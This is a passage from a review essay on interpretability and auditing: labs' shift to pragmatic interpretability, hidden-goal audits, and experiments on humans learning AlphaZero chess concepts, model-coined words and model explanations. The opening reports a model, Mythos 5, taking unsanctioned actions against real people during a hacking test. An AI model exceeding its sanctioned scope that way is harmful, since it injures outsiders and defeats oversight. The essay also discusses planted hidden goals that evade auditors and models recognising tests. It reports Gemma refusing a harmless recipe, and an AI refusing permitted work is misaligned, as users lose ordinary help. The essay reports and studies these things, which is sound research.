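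Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

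### What laboratories now expect

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that, over the previous year, it had moved to practical problems and away from the field's earlier aim of taking a network apart and explaining everything it does. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers to understanding models deeply and reliably are too great. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but Nanda and colleagues recommend setting a time limit and ending with a practical task to check that the findings are real.

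In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complicated methods. The weak results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks also support the change.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on decomposing networks into understandable parts and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need monitors that read activations. Another is the need to investigate incidents like the ones above and explain them to the public. Lindsey's argument differs from Nanda's because it stresses that the safety problems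 have become urgent, whereas DeepMind's team doubted that complete understanding was achievable.

Critics think the change gives up too much. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that nobody could have justified the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, in advance by their uses. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that NLAs provide neither understanding nor reliable monitoring, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The case of the Russian replies is a good answer to the worry about invented thoughts, because the researchers checked the NLA's suggestion against the training data. It doesn't answer the complaint about understanding, since the team found the cause of the behaviour without learning how the network produced it.

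Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disagrees with this pessimism. In October 2026, he argued that most neurons are legible with modern tools. If he is right, one of the main obstacles to reverse-engineering networks is smaller than Nanda supposed. But researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to explain how millions of them work together. Méloux and colleagues could inspect every neuron in the tiny XOR networks they studied, and they still found many explanations that fitted equally well.

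The disagreement matters most when auditors try to show that a model has no hidden goal. An NLA or a J-lens can give an auditor a lead to test. Finding nothing with either is only weak evidence that there is no hidden goal, because auditors with an NLA and no training data missed the planted goal at least 85% of the time. A complete account of a network could in principle rule out a hidden goal, which is a good reason to keep trying to produce such an account. Until someone does, developers deciding whether to release a model will have to rely on partial readings and on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

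## Experiments on people learning a machine's concepts

Auditing tools produce descriptions, word lists and scores, but a person still has to learn something from them. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie called a machine learner *ultra-strong* if it could communicate to people what it had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding test, which is whether human scientists taught by an AI can then solve problems that they couldn't solve before.

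*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns this idea into a measurement. One group of people studies examples alone, another studies a machine's explanations, and both then try new cases without looking back:

effect of the explanations = average score with them − average score without them

A machine is ultra-strong only if the effect is positive. The study concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to ask about next.

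### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program's network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations and estimating how good the resulting positions are. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rated worse, and looked for a direction v in the activations that separated them at every step:

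v · (activation on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation on the worse line)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and was (3, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the worse one. Only the first number differs between the lines, so the concept would be a direction along that number. Activations in the layers the team studied have 16,384 numbers, and the method favours directions that use few of them. It finds these directions without anyone having to name the concept in advance.

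The team searched two layers near the output, where positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more dimensions than positions from human games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer). In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

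Most of the directions that Schut and colleagues found were no use for teaching. To filter them, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To filter for novelty, the team then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A concept could pass the novelty filter and still be familiar to strong players if they know the idea but seldom get to use it.

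### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters had all held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
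|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these counts and the net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

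The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely with players this experienced, who search for unusual ideas all the time. But they had used random positions as a control for the AI student for this reason, and they could also have had some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. If those grandmasters had improved just as much, the particular concepts wouldn't have mattered.

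A player may also find AlphaZero's move without understanding it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square, while AlphaZero put it on g5. AlphaZero's bishop soon goes to e3 too, but only after provoking Black into advancing a pawn. This weakens Black's king enough to justify White's queen sacrifice a few moves later. Someone could choose g5 just because it looks odd and still score the point. The players' comments are better evidence of understanding. In another puzzle, one player explained a quiet queen move by what it stopped, what it protected and which pawn advance it prepared, though the player had AlphaZero's continuation available.

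The player tested on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The researchers admit it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. So a person may be able to learn part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone can define it, as children do with many ordinary concepts.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) includes a control group, which the chess study lacks. The task rewarded deliberately accepting losses, a strategy that a machine had discovered. In some populations, the first generation of learners could learn from machine players, and later generations learned from earlier ones. Other populations contained only people. Learners in the populations that began with machине players earned about 405 more than those in the all-human populations in the first generation,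 and still earned about 229 more in the fourth, when they no longer had direct contact with the machines. The researchers also counted how many players could describe the strategy in words, which is a better test of understanding than counting good moves.

### New words for machine concepts

The chess players learned concepts from examples, without names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that understanding AI systems will require new words. When researchers found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", so people may assume that it responds to what they mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar word would remind them that it might not. Words are also short enough to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". A full account of a network is too detailed to use, and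 words leave out most of that detail.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in ordinary English could perhaps express any concept, but they argue that it would be too cumbersome. Their title is therefore an exaggeration, since the argument is now about convenience. Convenience still matters if people would otherwise need a paragraph every time they mention the concept. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because such systems can do things that people don't yet know how to do. Others expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

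Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of replies, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. In one experiment, Google's Gemma wrote several replies to each request and scored them itself. The researchers then trained a word to stand for whatever distinguished its highest-scoring replies from its lowest-scoring ones.

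Gemma later gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to replies it wrote when asked to be "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 to those it wrote when asked to be "extremely not" the new word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the replies it scored lowest. Someone could learn from this that Gemma tends to give its own refusals low scores. But the experiment tested only whether the word worked on Gemma, and didn't measure whether it helped a person predict Gemma's scores.

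### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-4B on new words for seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers, and asked the model to define them. Using these words closed, on average, 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model had never seen a description of any of the words, yet when asked about the one for wrong answers, it wrote that such answers lacked complete, coherent or meaningful content and compared them to "a digital shrug".

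A definition like this could be made up, so the team tested whether it produced the same behaviour as the word. Another model condensed Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about each word into a single instruction, which the team then put into the prompt in place of the word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, the instruction closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself.

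Single-word synonyms worked less well, but some of them were surprising. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". The team tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65%

of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma flatter the user, and asking for a "tiny" one made its answers somewhat more wrong.

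These synonyms show that a definition can pass a causal test and still give a person very little information. The test replaces the word with its definition and checks whether the model responds in the same way. "Lack" does fairly well on this test, but most readers would guess wrong about what it does. People also already had the seven concepts. The team did train one word for a property that a machine defines, which is that Gemini assigns a higher probability to the reply than to a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time when it saw five examples instead. Nobody tested whether people could learn to recognise them.

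### Do explanations help people predict a model?

One way to test an explanation of a model's answer is to change the question and ask people to predict the model's new answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 participants do this for GPT-4, now an old model. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a related question. They then did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

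When participants saw the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The version with the explanation always came last, so some of the increase in both confidence and accuracy may have come from seeing the problem a second time.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They helped less when the new question changed an assumption, such as whether the president would visit Berlin if France had a president and no king. Accuracy on these questions was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Sometimes an explanation led people away from a correct guess. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what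 it would say about police officers.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and the language models used as stand-ins for them, but the evidence for people is thin. Weak models gained about 30 percentage points and strong ones about 15, so a study that used only models would have greatly overestimated the benefit to human readers.

The benefit also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes, which are closer to what an auditor cares about. Its predictors, five AI models up to Claude Opus 4.8, gained nothing from explanations written by two Qwen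 models. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Details that a natural language autoencoder invents could mislead a capable auditor in the same way.

People may misunderstand how a model works even when they can read its reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants had to identify which of four earlier steps in a text, if removed, would change a later step. The study concludes that people infer dependencies between the steps that don't match how the model produced them.

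### Concepts of reward and value

Most of what people have clearly learned from machines so far is how to play games, such as where to put a bishop or when to accept a loss. A few experiments have tested whether people can understand what an agent is rewarded for, but all of them used games.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent predicted, some saw maps of what it was attending to, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

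Towers, Du and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can read a reward function in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different reward functions, which rewarded eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. A hundred participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision and had to pick the agent's reward function from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

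| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most affected its next action | 22.5% |

The reward forecast is essentially a value estimate broken down by time step. Participants who saw it identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three agents, they did little better than guessing. The forecast showed them how much reward the agent expected and when, but they had to work out for themselves what would earn it. Participants did best with the video, which showed them more of the agent's behaviour rather than anything inside the network.

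Participants were often confident despite performing poorly. Those who felt "very confident" after reading a description of the next action were right 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those who felt unconfident. How easy participants found an explanation was unrelated to how well they did with it. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies of agents with different rewards also found high confidence and poor performance. The agents sometimes played badly, which made their goals harder to spot. Several participants also found the instructions confusing, so explaining the task better might raise these scores.

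None of these studies taught people a concept of value from inside a language model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests doing so by having a person discuss with a model what it rates as a good response, then testing how well the person predicts its ratings of new ones. A reward model would be convenient to start with because its scores are known exactly. One group could study replies with their scores, and another could also see which features raised or lowered each score. If the second group predicted the ranking of new replies better, including replies on unfamiliar subjects, people would have learned something about what the model rewards beyond what the scored examples taught.
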